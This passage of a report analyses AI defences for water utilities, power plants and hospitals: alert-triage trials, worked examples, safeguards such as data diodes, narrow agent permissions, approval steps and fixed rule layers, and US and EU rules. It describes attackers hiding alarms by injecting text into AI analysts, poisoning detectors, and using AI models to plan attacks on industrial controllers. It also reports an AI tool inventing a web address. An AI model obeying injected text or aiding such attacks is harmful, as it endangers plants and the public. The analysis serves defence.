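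Some operators also risked losing control of their equipment. CISA advised water utilities to disconnect their PLCs from the internet and keep a clean backup, in case an intruder had changed the password and locked them out. Small utilities were among the victims, according to the National Rural Water Association and CISA's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*. How the attackers got into the Minnesota systems remains unclear. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities* discusses a known flaw in Rockwell equipment but notes that investigators had not confirmed its use there. Tenable, which sells software for finding such flaws, also says operations were disrupted in all of the Minnesota communities, a stronger claim than the state made.

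In Britain, a cyberattack took a small power plant offline for four days in July. The Telegraph broke the story and blamed hackers linked to Iran (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). The government said the energy system was never at risk, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026). A similar shutdown at a town's only water plant would matter much more, because a town usually cannot replace that plant, while a grid can replace a small generator fairly easily. Sabin reported in late August that the type of power plant and the devices the hackers had reached were still unknown. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

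In these events, it was the attackers who used AI. In August, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It describes intruders who search the internet for exposed Siemens controllers, get in through default passwords or known flaws, and use AI to write and improve their attack scripts. The scripts imitate legitimate monitoring tools and can both read and change a controller's memory. The agencies believe that the intruders are mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption. TechInformed points out that, unlike the April advisory, this one does not attribute the activity to Iran or anyone else.

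According to the advisory, the targeted models include Siemens safety controllers, and the agencies warn that intruders could manipulate interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. An attacker might then disable the last safeguard as well as the defensive AI that should raise the alarm. Plants with a separate mechanical safety device would survive this better than those that rely on controllers alone.

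The agencies recommend intrusion detection designed for industrial systems that keeps a baseline of legitimate behaviour and flags departures from it. If a malicious tool disguised as monitoring software is already reading the controller while the detector learns that baseline, the detector may treat the tool's activity as normal. Operators can reduce this risk by first checking which computers have a reason to connect to their controllers. The agencies put a similar inventory at the top of their list.

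None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of attackers entering a power grid, a water utility or a hospital through defensive AI. The agencies do not name a defensive AI tool as a way in, and Sabin's account of the American and British attacks does not mention one. This is only moderately reassuring, because investigators have not published full accounts of the summer's attacks and many small water utilities probably have no defensive AI to exploit. An attacker has no reason to deceive a model when a controller is on the internet with its default password. The clearest confirmed example of a defensive tool that let attackers in is still Trivy, which is not an AI tool.

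## What operators gain from AI defence

A defensive tool that attackers can sometimes fool may still be worth having if it helps staff stop attacks they would otherwise miss. The clearest potential benefit is sorting alerts, because many security teams receive far more than they can read. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a SANS survey in which two-thirds of security operations centre (SOC) teams could not keep up, and adds that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

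Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied security alerts at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, where a security operations team of nine protects thousands of servers. From 2018 to 2022, the centre's network monitoring tool raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only about 0.01% were related to successful attacks. At least 27% recorded failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate reason.

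A better detector would help less than expected because, when attacks are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) bases this explanation on a calculation by the researcher Axelsson.

### Sorting a thousand alarms

In an invented example, the computers of a large water utility produce a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and also raises 1,000 false alarms. It is right about 99.9% of the harmless events, yet fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Staff have time to check 100 alarms. If they choose at random, the number of attacks they find is on average

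9 × 100 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9

The utility then installs an AI analyst that keeps 95% of the true alarms and drops 95% of the false ones. About 8.6 true alarms and 50 false ones remain. Staff can check them all, so they find 8.6 attacks. If attackers can hide a share *h* of those true alarms from staff by misleading the AI analyst, staff find

8.55 × (1 − h)

| Situation | Alarms left to check | Attacks found |
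|---|---|---|
| No AI analyst, 100 random checks | 1,009 | 0.9 |
| AI analyst, nothing hidden | 59 | 8.6 |
| AI analyst, 30% hidden | 56 | 6.0 |
| AI analyst, 60% hidden | 53 | 3.4 |
| AI analyst, 90% hidden | 51 | 0.9 |

If injected text succeeds more than roughly 90% of the time, the AI analyst leaves staff worse off than random checks would. Success rates in the experiments ranged from zero to 96%, and most were below that threshold. Staff also have time for at least 40 more checks, and if they use it to check a random sample of the alarms that the AI analyst dropped, the threshold rises to about 95%.

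The example's most serious flaw is that it treats all attacks as equally harmful. Suppose eight of the nine detected attacks are routine, and the ninth comes from an intruder who has studied this AI analyst and can always fool it. Staff now find 7.6 of the routine attacks instead of 0.8, but their chance of finding the targeted one falls from about 10% to zero. If the targeted attack would do more than about 70 times as much harm as a routine one, the utility is worse off overall. An attack that stops the town's pumps could easily do that much more harm than unwanted software on an office laptop.

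The example's other simplifications partly cancel out. Experienced staff don't choose alarms at random, so 0.9 is probably too low. An attack often raises several alarms, and the attacker has to hide them all. But the example also assumes that staff recognise every attack they check and stop it in time, and it leaves out the danger that a defensive agent adds.

Real alerts can be much harder to sort than these. On the quietest days at the Illinois centre, a filter as good as the one in the example would have left about 1,200 of 24,000 alerts. A team able to check 100 of them would see about 8% of the true alerts, compared with 0.4% without the filter. That is 19 times as many, but the team would still miss most of them. Sorting also cannot recover attacks that the detector missed. Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in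 the period.

### How well AI analysts sort alerts

Common designs for AI analysts fall well short of the 95% in the example. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five of them on 1,247 alerts from a simulated office network, 225 of which came from an attack. Each design could search the surrounding logs before deciding, yet the designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Many of these errors followed a search that returned nothing, which the models treated as evidence that the alert was harmless. Asking a model to review its own verdict usually made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

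The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from noisy scans of a website. The system missed all three alerts about scans for other network services and one of the two about an intruder gaining higher privileges. Alerts about intruders gaining privileges are rare and dangerous, and the overall miss rate is a poor guide to how well the system catches them.

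Each alert cost about $0.11 to process. That comes to $111 a day in the invented example, but about $2,600 on the Illinois centre's quietest days. The tests mainly used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A small open model that an operator could run in-house did almost as well in the new system, so the system's design seems to have mattered more than the model.

An AI analyst can do worse than chance. In *CT0* (2026), a model built for cybersecurity had to choose about a quarter of 47,064 groups of alerts for review. Its selection contained 6.0% of the groups that belonged to attacks. A random selection would have contained about a quarter, and a simple rule that ranked groups by their number of alerts reached 42.4%. The model saw only the type of alert and a rough count, and could not search the logs. Both studies drew on the same family of simulated attacks, which suggests that an AI analyst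 needs access to evidence at least as much as skill. However, wider access also exposes it to more text that an outsider may have written.

### Trials with security staff

Three studies measured how people work with AI security tools. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial on sorting emails that employees had flagged as suspicious. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, tested an AI analyst made by Dropzone AI. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built their own tool and studied its use in a university's security operations centre (SOC).

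| Study | Who took part | Task | Speed with AI | Accuracy with AI | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 analysts from outside Microsoft, assigned at random | 25 emails each | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | F1 score up to 77% higher | Microsoft, which sells the tool |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 security staff, assigned at random | Two simulated cloud alerts | 45% and 61% faster | Higher, but accounts differ on how much | Dropzone AI supported the project |
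| Banstola and colleagues | Six analysts, with no control group | 108 real tickets | An estimated 30% to 50% less time | Not measured | US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research |

Microsoft's figure of 6.5 assumes that its tool makes no mistakes, which was true of the 93 emails in the sample, and that nobody checks the emails it clears. On larger samples, Microsoft had measured the tool's accuracy at about 80%. Bono recalculated the gain using that accuracy and a higher share of malicious emails, and got a figure of 3.1. At 80% accuracy, staff with the tool found about the same share of malicious emails as staff without it, but they saved time and raised fewer false alarms.

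Bono also planted wrong verdicts to see whether people would notice. Analysts who saw the tool's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. They were more careful with emails that the tool called malicious, and spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. Bono concludes that people add little by checking cleared emails, so the tool may as well close them automatically. But the analysts still caught more than half of the malicious emails that the tool had cleared, and automatic closing would miss these. This would matter more if attackers wrote their emails specifically to get past the tool.

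The Cloud Security Alliance reports that AI improved accuracy in the Dropzone trial by 22% on one alert and 29% on the other. *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (Virtualization Review, 2025) gives scores of 97% with AI and 86% without it for one alert, and 85% and 81% for the other, which would be gains of only 13% and 5%. The two accounts may use different measures. They agree on speed. They also agree that people working without AI wrote less detailed reports on the second alert, presumably because they were tired. The Alliance says that Dropzone had no influence on the content.

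The university study is the most realistic of the three because it used live tickets, though the researchers also built the tool they were judging. The tool could search logs but not change anything. Analysts used at least part of its text in 91% of their reports, but kept its verdict in only 67%. Most disagreements arose because the tool's verdict was uncertain and the analyst knew the activity was ordinary for a university. In one ticket, the tool wrongly treated a reference link about some malware as evidence that a computer was infected. In another, it invented a web address, which the analyst discovered by asking where it had come from.

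The savings in time are less certain. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket with the tool, compared with their own estimate of 15 without it. Another took 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the tool. Nobody independently redid the tickets to check whether the tool had led analysts to miss an attack. By the end one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", which is good evidence that the tool is useful but also a reason to worry about dependence. The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* regarded over-reliance as a central risk.

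None of these studies included an attacker trying to mislead the AI. An earlier Microsoft study co-written by Bono, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), used live data from more than 150 organisations but could not establish that AI had caused the gains. A survey of the research, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

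AI defences may work less well in everyday use than in trials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* describes a SANS survey in which 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning in their security operations centre (SOC), but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The trade site CyberSensus reports another survey in which the use of AI agents in SOCs more than doubled in a year while their perceived value barely changed.

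### Results from hospitals and utilities

These hospital results come from vendors or their customers. Alberta Health Services in Canada told VentureBeat that Securonix's AI had cut response time for serious incidents by more than 30% and false alarms by 90%. In Trend Micro's *Northeast Georgia Health System*, a US hospital group reports nearly 50% less work for its security team. Prophet Security says its AI completed 11,065 investigations in three months for another US healthcare provider and identified 223 malicious alerts.

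These figures may well be accurate, but they mostly describe saved time and removed alerts. A system that closed nine out of ten alerts at random would also cut false alarms by 90%. To judge the benefit, a hospital would need to know how many alerts about real attacks the AI closed, and how a similar hospital performed without it. Prophet Security's claim to save 14,750 hours a year is easier to check. It works out at 20 minutes saved per investigation, in line with the university analysts' estimate for working by hand.

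The trials covered email, cloud alerts and a university network, so they are weak evidence about alarms from pumps and breakers. Dedicated OT detection platforms did well in the SANS survey of industrial operators, which is encouraging for utilities, but the survey did not compare similar plants with and without these platforms.

### Whether faster attacks require faster defence

People who want more AI in defence argue that attackers are becoming too fast for human teams. The evidence that AI helps attackers is now strong. In 2025, the security company Forescout tested 50 AI models and found that 55% failed at basic research into software flaws and 93% failed to develop a way to exploit one. In 2026, all the models it tested completed the research tasks and half produced a simple exploit without help, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to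 autonomous hackers?*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no commercial interest in AI, found a similar trend. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated company network and a simulated industrial control system. Stronger models have been released since then. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during an attack added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

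In October 2026 the company Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps towards a given goal. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download, succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%.

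Frenos, which sells security for industrial systems, did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The tests also covered only planning, and a plan that looks sound may still fail because the real plant differs from its documentation. But Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said better tools could have improved the results. The wide range of scores means that an attacker's choice of model matters a great deal, at least until the open models catch up.

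Booz Allen, a consultancy that also sells security services, tested AI models in its own isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that found Claude could help hackers develop attacks on PLCs that water utilities use.

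Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water utility that serves the Monterrey area, according to Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026). Alspach describes how Claude examined the utility's office network, identified a gateway to its industrial systems and researched how to get in. AI helped the intruder find the gateway quickly, but the attempt to get through it failed. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) explains that the utility's reasonably good passwords stopped the attempt.

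Attackers' speed alone does not justify using an AI analyst. If an intruder can reach the control network in 16 minutes, a report that a person must act on may come too late. Even with AI, the three busiest analysts at the university took a median of 8 to 21 minutes to close a ticket after opening it. To stop such an attack reliably, a defence must act without waiting for approval or already be in place when the intruder arrives. Automatic action does not require a language model. Since 2020 the Illinois centre has used a router to block suspicious addresses in real time in response to some alerts from its rule-based monitoring.

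Intruders' lack of knowledge about the equipment has probably protected plants more than their lack of speed. Help Net Security reviews about 40 industrial incidents that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful affected machinery. In one, an intruder at an Israeli food producer forced open the valves of a refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors. In the damaging attacks, unlike the others, the intruder understood the equipment well enough to break it. AI makes that knowledge much easier to get. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint told Alspach that studying a rare system might now take "$3 and three minutes with an LLM".

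In a 2026 SANS survey, 95% of security leaders believed that attackers were already using AI, but only 16% had changed their priorities to defend against it. These changes need not involve AI. CISA published a guide to defending against AI hacking tools in late 2026, after incidents at government bodies and infrastructure operators. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) advises readers to keep patching known flaws and fixing weak configurations, because the tools look for these weaknesses.

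### AI compared with cheaper measures

Taking a controller off the internet protects it however fast or knowledgeable the attacker is. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that even intruders with AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers looked for targets with ordinary internet scans. Those scans cannot find a disconnected controller, which makes it harder to attack.

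In the invented example, suppose six of the 10 attacks arrive through exposed controllers. Disconnecting those controllers prevents all six. The AI analyst would lead staff to 8.6 attacks, but staff would still have to stop each one in time, and attackers who misled the AI would reduce that number. Prevention is especially valuable in a plant because, as Sabin points out, industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt it. However, engineers who used the connection to reach distant pumping stations would need another way in.

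Separating networks also seems to hinder intruders more than adding tools does. In a summary of the 2026 report by the industrial security company Dragos, SANS writes that intruders moved quickly through flat networks, where any machine can reach any other, and more slowly and noticeably through well-separated ones. SANS attributes the difference to network structure rather than tooling, intelligence or staffing. That judgement is based on casework, not a controlled comparison, and SANS teaches courses on designing such networks.

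Operators can get some of the benefit of an AI analyst without one. In risk-based alerting, each suspicious event adds to a score, which rises faster for important machines, and staff examine the highest scores first. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites one security operations centre where the share of alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%. If the scoring discarded no real attacks, the same proportional improvement would leave about 216 alarms in the invented example, and staff who checked 100 of them would find about 4.2 attacks.

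Compared with random checks, the AI analyst is worthwhile until attackers can hide about 90% of the true alarms, but that threshold falls to about 51% when the comparison is with risk-based alerting. An operator that has never tuned its alerts may therefore credit AI with gains that could have come from a set of scoring rules, which no one can persuade to close an alert.

Better detection rules also reduce the workload. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause much less unnecessary work if they limit repeated alerts and distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and a SOC that applied such principles kept its coverage. But staff often silence a noisy rule by adding exceptions, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* found that these accumulate and persist. An intruder whose activity happens to match an old exception raises no alarm, even without any skill at deceiving a model.

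The best choice depends heavily on the operator. A rural water utility with one part-time technician may have few alerts to sort and nobody to read the results, so an AI analyst would add little. Disconnecting an exposed controller could remove the utility's largest risk. A hospital group cannot disconnect its email or patient portal, and it has the long queues of alerts that AI handled well in the trials, so it has more to gain from an AI analyst, even an imperfect one.

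## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what they cost

An operator can assume that someone will eventually deceive its AI analyst or defensive agent, and design the rest of the system to limit the harm. The joint guidance of December 2025 contains many such measures, and *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA published in April with four other US departments and agencies, contains more. Under zero trust, the system checks who is making each request and how risky it is, even if the request comes from inside the network. CISA and its co-authors say that applying the office version wholesale to plants is "neither reasonable nor feasible". A check that locks out an operator at the wrong moment could cause an accident.

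### A one-way path out of the plant

The strictest way to send plant data to an outside AI tool is through a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the plant's side, a receiver on the other, and nothing that could carry a signal back. A firewall can restrict data to the same direction more cheaply, but an administrator can misconfigure it, and an intruder with the right password can change its rules.

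A hijacked AI analyst behind a data diode can give staff bad advice but cannot send a command to the PLC. The diode also lets false readings out of the plant, so an attacker who controls the tank's level sensor can still poison a detector that retrains on the exported data.

The copy of the data creates a smaller risk of its own. CISA and its partners note in the December guidance that attackers can use centralised operating data to plan a more precise attack on the equipment. The poisoning experiments assumed that the attacker knew a sensor's past readings, which a stolen copy would provide.

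The drawbacks are mostly practical. Many network protocols require a reply, so the plant needs extra software at both ends of the diode, and lost data can be recovered only if the sender repeats it. A vendor's engineer cannot log in through a diode to repair a controller, so the utility must either wait for a visit or open a separate route for remote access, which an intruder might also use. CISA recommends protecting that route with a jump host, a well-protected computer that serves as the only entry point and requires a second proof of identity besides the password. USB sticks can bypass both the diode and the jump host, so staff need rules for them too.

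### Narrow permissions for agents

A defensive agent needs to reach the machines it protects, so a diode would stop it from working. The operator can give it only the permissions its job requires. A water utility's agent might read all the office logs and isolate office laptops, but have no password for the plant firewall. Someone who hijacks the agent can then disrupt the billing department but not the pumps.

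This works only if office accounts cannot log in to anything in the plant. Many organisations manage their accounts with Active Directory, a Microsoft system that controls who can log in where. In the April guide, CISA advises organisations that use it in the plant to keep a separate one there, because intruders who steal credentials from a shared one can move from the office into the plant. Some controllers also allow separate read and write permissions for individual values, so a detector could read the tank level without being able to change the set point.

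With "just-in-time" access, an agent or a vendor's engineer gets a powerful account only for a limited period, such as a maintenance window. If access arrives late, staff may invent unofficial workarounds, and in an emergency the delay could be dangerous. CISA therefore considers emergency "break-glass" accounts essential. These bypass the usual checks, which also makes them attractive to intruders, so someone has to monitor them.

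Old equipment makes it harder to restrict an AI agent's permissions. Several operators may share one account on a controller, and most plant networks have no authentication, so the restrictions have to go on the network around the device. Narrow permissions also don't improve an agent's judgement, so an agent whose task includes closing alerts can still close one about a real intrusion.

### Whether human approval works

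An approval step should stop a hijacked agent from carrying out a harmful command if the reviewer checks the command properly. Psychologists have long doubted that reviewers do. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to point out a problem. The students missed 41% of those problems, while students without the aid missed 3%. The Microsoft trial on suspicious emails found a smaller gap of the same kind, 46% against 17%.

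Frequent prompts make this problem worse. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding them was often right, because many were irrelevant. But people who dismiss nine prompts out of ten may well dismiss the tenth out of habit. However, the university analysts who worked with an AI tool on live tickets rejected about a third of its verdicts. None of these studies tested people who approve an agent's commands in a plant or a hospital.

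By a rough calculation, requiring human approval might halve the number of machines isolated by mistake. The hospital agent in the earlier invented example wrongly isolated about 36 machines a year. Suppose it proposes five isolations a day, or 1,825 a year, so that about one in 50 is wrong. If reviewers miss 46% of the wrong ones, as in the Microsoft trial, about 17 still go ahead. At 10 minutes per check, the reviews take around 300 hours a year, or about a sixth of a full-time job.

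Approval also takes time that an intruder can use. The AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, and at night a reviewer may not see the request by then. CISA suggests that operators decide in advance when to disconnect a system and who may do it, review the plan at least every quarter and test it every year. For example, if an intruder has reached the safety controllers' network, shutting the plant down at once may cost money but prevent an injury. If only a disconnected engineering computer is infected, the plant can keep running.

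Reviewers probably do better when they see few requests, all of them important. A hospital could require approval only for proposals that affect machines patients depend on. It could also occasionally insert a deliberately wrong proposal, as Microsoft's researcher did with verdicts on emails, and count how many the reviewers catch. This takes little effort and would show whether the approval step works.

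### Rules that the model cannot override

A fixed rule does not depend on anyone's attention. The operator puts a small conventional program between the agent and the firewall that checks every request against a list. The list might allow the agent to isolate office computers, at most five an hour, but never a PLC or the health-record server. Because the program doesn't interpret text, an injected instruction cannot make it allow an exception.

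With that limit, a hijacked or faulty agent could disconnect at most 40 computers during an eight-hour night shift. But ransomware can spread to hundreds of machines in an hour, and the limit would then hold back a correct response until someone on duty lifted it. An intruder who learns which machines are exempt has good reason to hide on them. Staff also need to keep the list of exempt machines up to date, because a replacement server that nobody adds is not protected from disconnection.

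Engineers can put similar limits in the plant itself. A PLC that rejects any sodium hydroxide set point above 200 parts per million would block the 11,100 reported at Oldsmar, no matter who or what sent it. But an intruder who can reprogram the PLC can remove the limit. A dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount would still protect the water, though replacing a pump costs far more than changing a line of code.

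### Returning to conventional or manual control

In the December guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to set in advance the level of AI performance below which staff switch back to conventional tools. They also say emergency plans should cover AI failures, including how to bypass or replace the system. These measures limit how long a poisoned detector or a hijacked agent can do damage, but only once somebody notices the problem.

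If a detector only raises alarms, staff can easily switch it off and rely on fixed alarms for high and low levels. An AI analyst is harder to replace, because a hospital that depends on one may no longer have enough staff to sort alerts by hand. The operator has to either pay for extra staff or accept that some alerts will go unread.

An attacker might also force the fallback, for example by making a detector raise false alarms all week so that tired engineers switch it off just before the real attack. A sudden decline in a detector's performance is therefore a reason to look for an intruder as well as call the vendor.

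Staff need regular drills to be able to run equipment by hand. These drills take them away from other duties, and a mistake during a drill on live equipment can cause an outage.

### Component lists, signatures and staged updates

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a product. If an operator learns that attackers have published a malicious version of LiteLLM, it can use the list to find out within minutes whether its AI analyst uses that library. The list does not reveal a backdoor in a model, because a model with a backdoor looks like any other component. The agencies recommend asking vendors for SBOMs, but CISA acknowledges that they rarely exist for older industrial products. Operators of those products can at least examine how the vendor handles reports of flaws. Small operators may also have nobody to read the lists.

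A digital signature on a model or update stops an attacker who tampers with the file on a download site, but not one who poisons the training data or takes over the vendor's release system, as happened to LiteLLM. Checking signatures takes little effort once the vendor provides them.

Staged updates protect against a wider range of problems. The operator installs an update on a test machine, then at one site, and later everywhere else. For security software, CISA recommends a staging server in a buffer zone between the plant and the outside world. The server downloads updates and passes them on, so the machines in the plant never contact the vendor directly. A week's delay would have kept out the malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM in March 2026. But it also delays legitimate fixes and doesn't stop a backdoor that stays inactive for months.

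Staged rollouts have to cover detection data as well as programs. CrowdStrike's customers could already delay new versions of its software in July 2024, but the faulty file was detection data, which the company sent to everyone at once. CISA concedes that a separate test system may cost too much for some operators, and suggests that those operators ask vendors about their testing.

Retraining a detector is also an update, though the operator may not see it that way. In the April guide, CISA recommends that engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review any change to a plant, with a full backup before and after. In the December guidance, CISA and its partners recommend continuously refining models with new plant data. A plant that retrains every night can hardly do both. Monthly retraining, with a review and a saved copy each time, would be a reasonable compromise. In the earlier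 tank example, the attacker would then need almost six years, instead of ten weeks, to complete the 70 rounds of poisoning. The detector would be less accurate towards the end of each month and would probably raise more false alarms.

### A second detector that uses different data

Thresholds and drift caps make a single detector harder to poison, but an operator can also add a detector that doesn't learn from plant data at all. CISA distinguishes detection that learns a baseline from detection based on a specification, in which engineers define the valid behaviour themselves. For a water tank, physics supplies a simple specification:

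change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the tank

In an invented example, a tank with an area of 100 square metres receives 50 cubic metres of water an hour and loses 30, so the level should rise by 20 cm an hour. If each flow meter is accurate to 2%, the calculated rise can be wrong by up to 1.6 cm over that hour. The calculation would therefore reveal a false reading that suddenly drops by 40 cm, even if the learning detector had been poisoned for months.

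After its first step, the falsehood in the earlier example grew by only half a centimetre a day. The calculation would miss that growth because the flow meters' errors could add up to 38 cm over the same day, but an engineer who reads the gauge on the tank every week would notice it.

How the operator combines the alarms matters a great deal. Suppose detector A misses 20% of attacks, detector B misses 30%, their errors are unrelated, and each raises two false alarms a week.

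| When the alarm sounds | Attacks missed | Attacks missed if A has been blinded | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone decides | 20% | 100% | 2 |
| Either A or B is enough | 6% | 30% | About 4 |
| A and B must agree | 44% | 100% | Almost none |

If an alarm sounds when either of two detectors flags an attack, an attacker has to fool both, but the operator gets roughly twice as many false alarms as with a single detector. An operator annoyed by false alarms may instead require both detectors to agree, but then an attacker has to fool only one.

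The second detector also needs its own source of data. If the level and flow readings both pass through the same PLC and network, an intruder in either can falsify both readings. A separate meter's reading of the pump's electricity use is harder to fake. CISA suggests that monitoring may need its own network, which means more cables and switches to buy and maintain. Engineers also need time to write specifications and must update them whenever the process changes.

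### What US rules require

CISA's guidance is voluntary, and the binding US rules differ greatly between sectors. Power companies face the strictest rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards are mandatory for the high-voltage grid and larger power stations, with heavy fines for violations, but mostly don't apply to local distribution networks. For the more important systems, they require companies to control electronic access, send remote users through an intermediate system, and check the source and integrity of software before installing it. In 2025, federal regulators approved another standard, which requires some companies to watch for unusual activity inside their control networks. The first deadlines are in 2028. Companies can meet the standard without AI, but it will probably increase demand for anomaly detectors.

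Water utilities have much more freedom. Since 2018, federal law has required utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to computer systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must repeat this every five years. The law does not require specific technical safeguards, and the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its attempt to require basic ones.

The security rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act requires hospitals to analyse risks to electronic patient data, limit and record access to it, and plan how to keep working in an emergency. If an outside company's AI analyst reads logs that contain patient data, the hospital needs a contract that binds the company to protect that data. Makers of new internet-capable medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration a component list when they apply to sell them. None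 of these rules specifies a test for whether an attacker can poison or mislead a defensive model.

### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used to manage the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" from that category.

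A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the binding definition of a safety component in July but added no explicit exception for cybersecurity. The definition now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. The cybersecurity exclusion therefore depends on the recital and on guidelines that are also not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

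The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of where the draft guidelines draw the line.

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Watches traffic on a power grid's communication networks and alerts security staff | No |
| Finds anomalies in grid operating data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Yes |
| Finds anomalies in grid operating data for a human operator to check | No |
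| Acts as a pressure sensor in a water pressure monitoring system | Yes |

The second and third examples are hard to tell apart because a person makes the decision in both. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the same draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

An AI analyst that reads office logs is clearly outside the high-risk category. The status of a defensive agent that can disconnect a PLC is less clear, because the Commission's cybersecurity example only sends alerts and works independently of the systems that control the grid. Whether a detector on process data is high-risk depends largely on what the vendor says it is for. The same autoencoder could fall outside the high-risk rules as an intrusion detector but within them as a warning system for dangerous tank levels.

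The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take suitable measures against data poisoning and evasion, and to design human oversight with overreliance in mind. The exclusion exempts makers of security tools from these duties, even though attackers have a particular reason to deceive those tools.

Even a system that qualifies may not be covered by the rules for infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines treat it as high-risk only if the operator is a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate directive. A small water utility may well not have this designation. Operators do not have to tell a vendor about their designation, and can instead write the high-risk requirements into the purchase contract.

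The duties for these infrastructure systems were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, which covers quality management.

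Hospitals are not part of the infrastructure category, but AI inside a medical device can be high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products, which apply from 2 August 2028. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) notes that the draft guidelines for products name cybersecurity AI as potentially covered. The rules might therefore apply to a detector built into an infusion pump but not to an AI analyst on the hospital's network.

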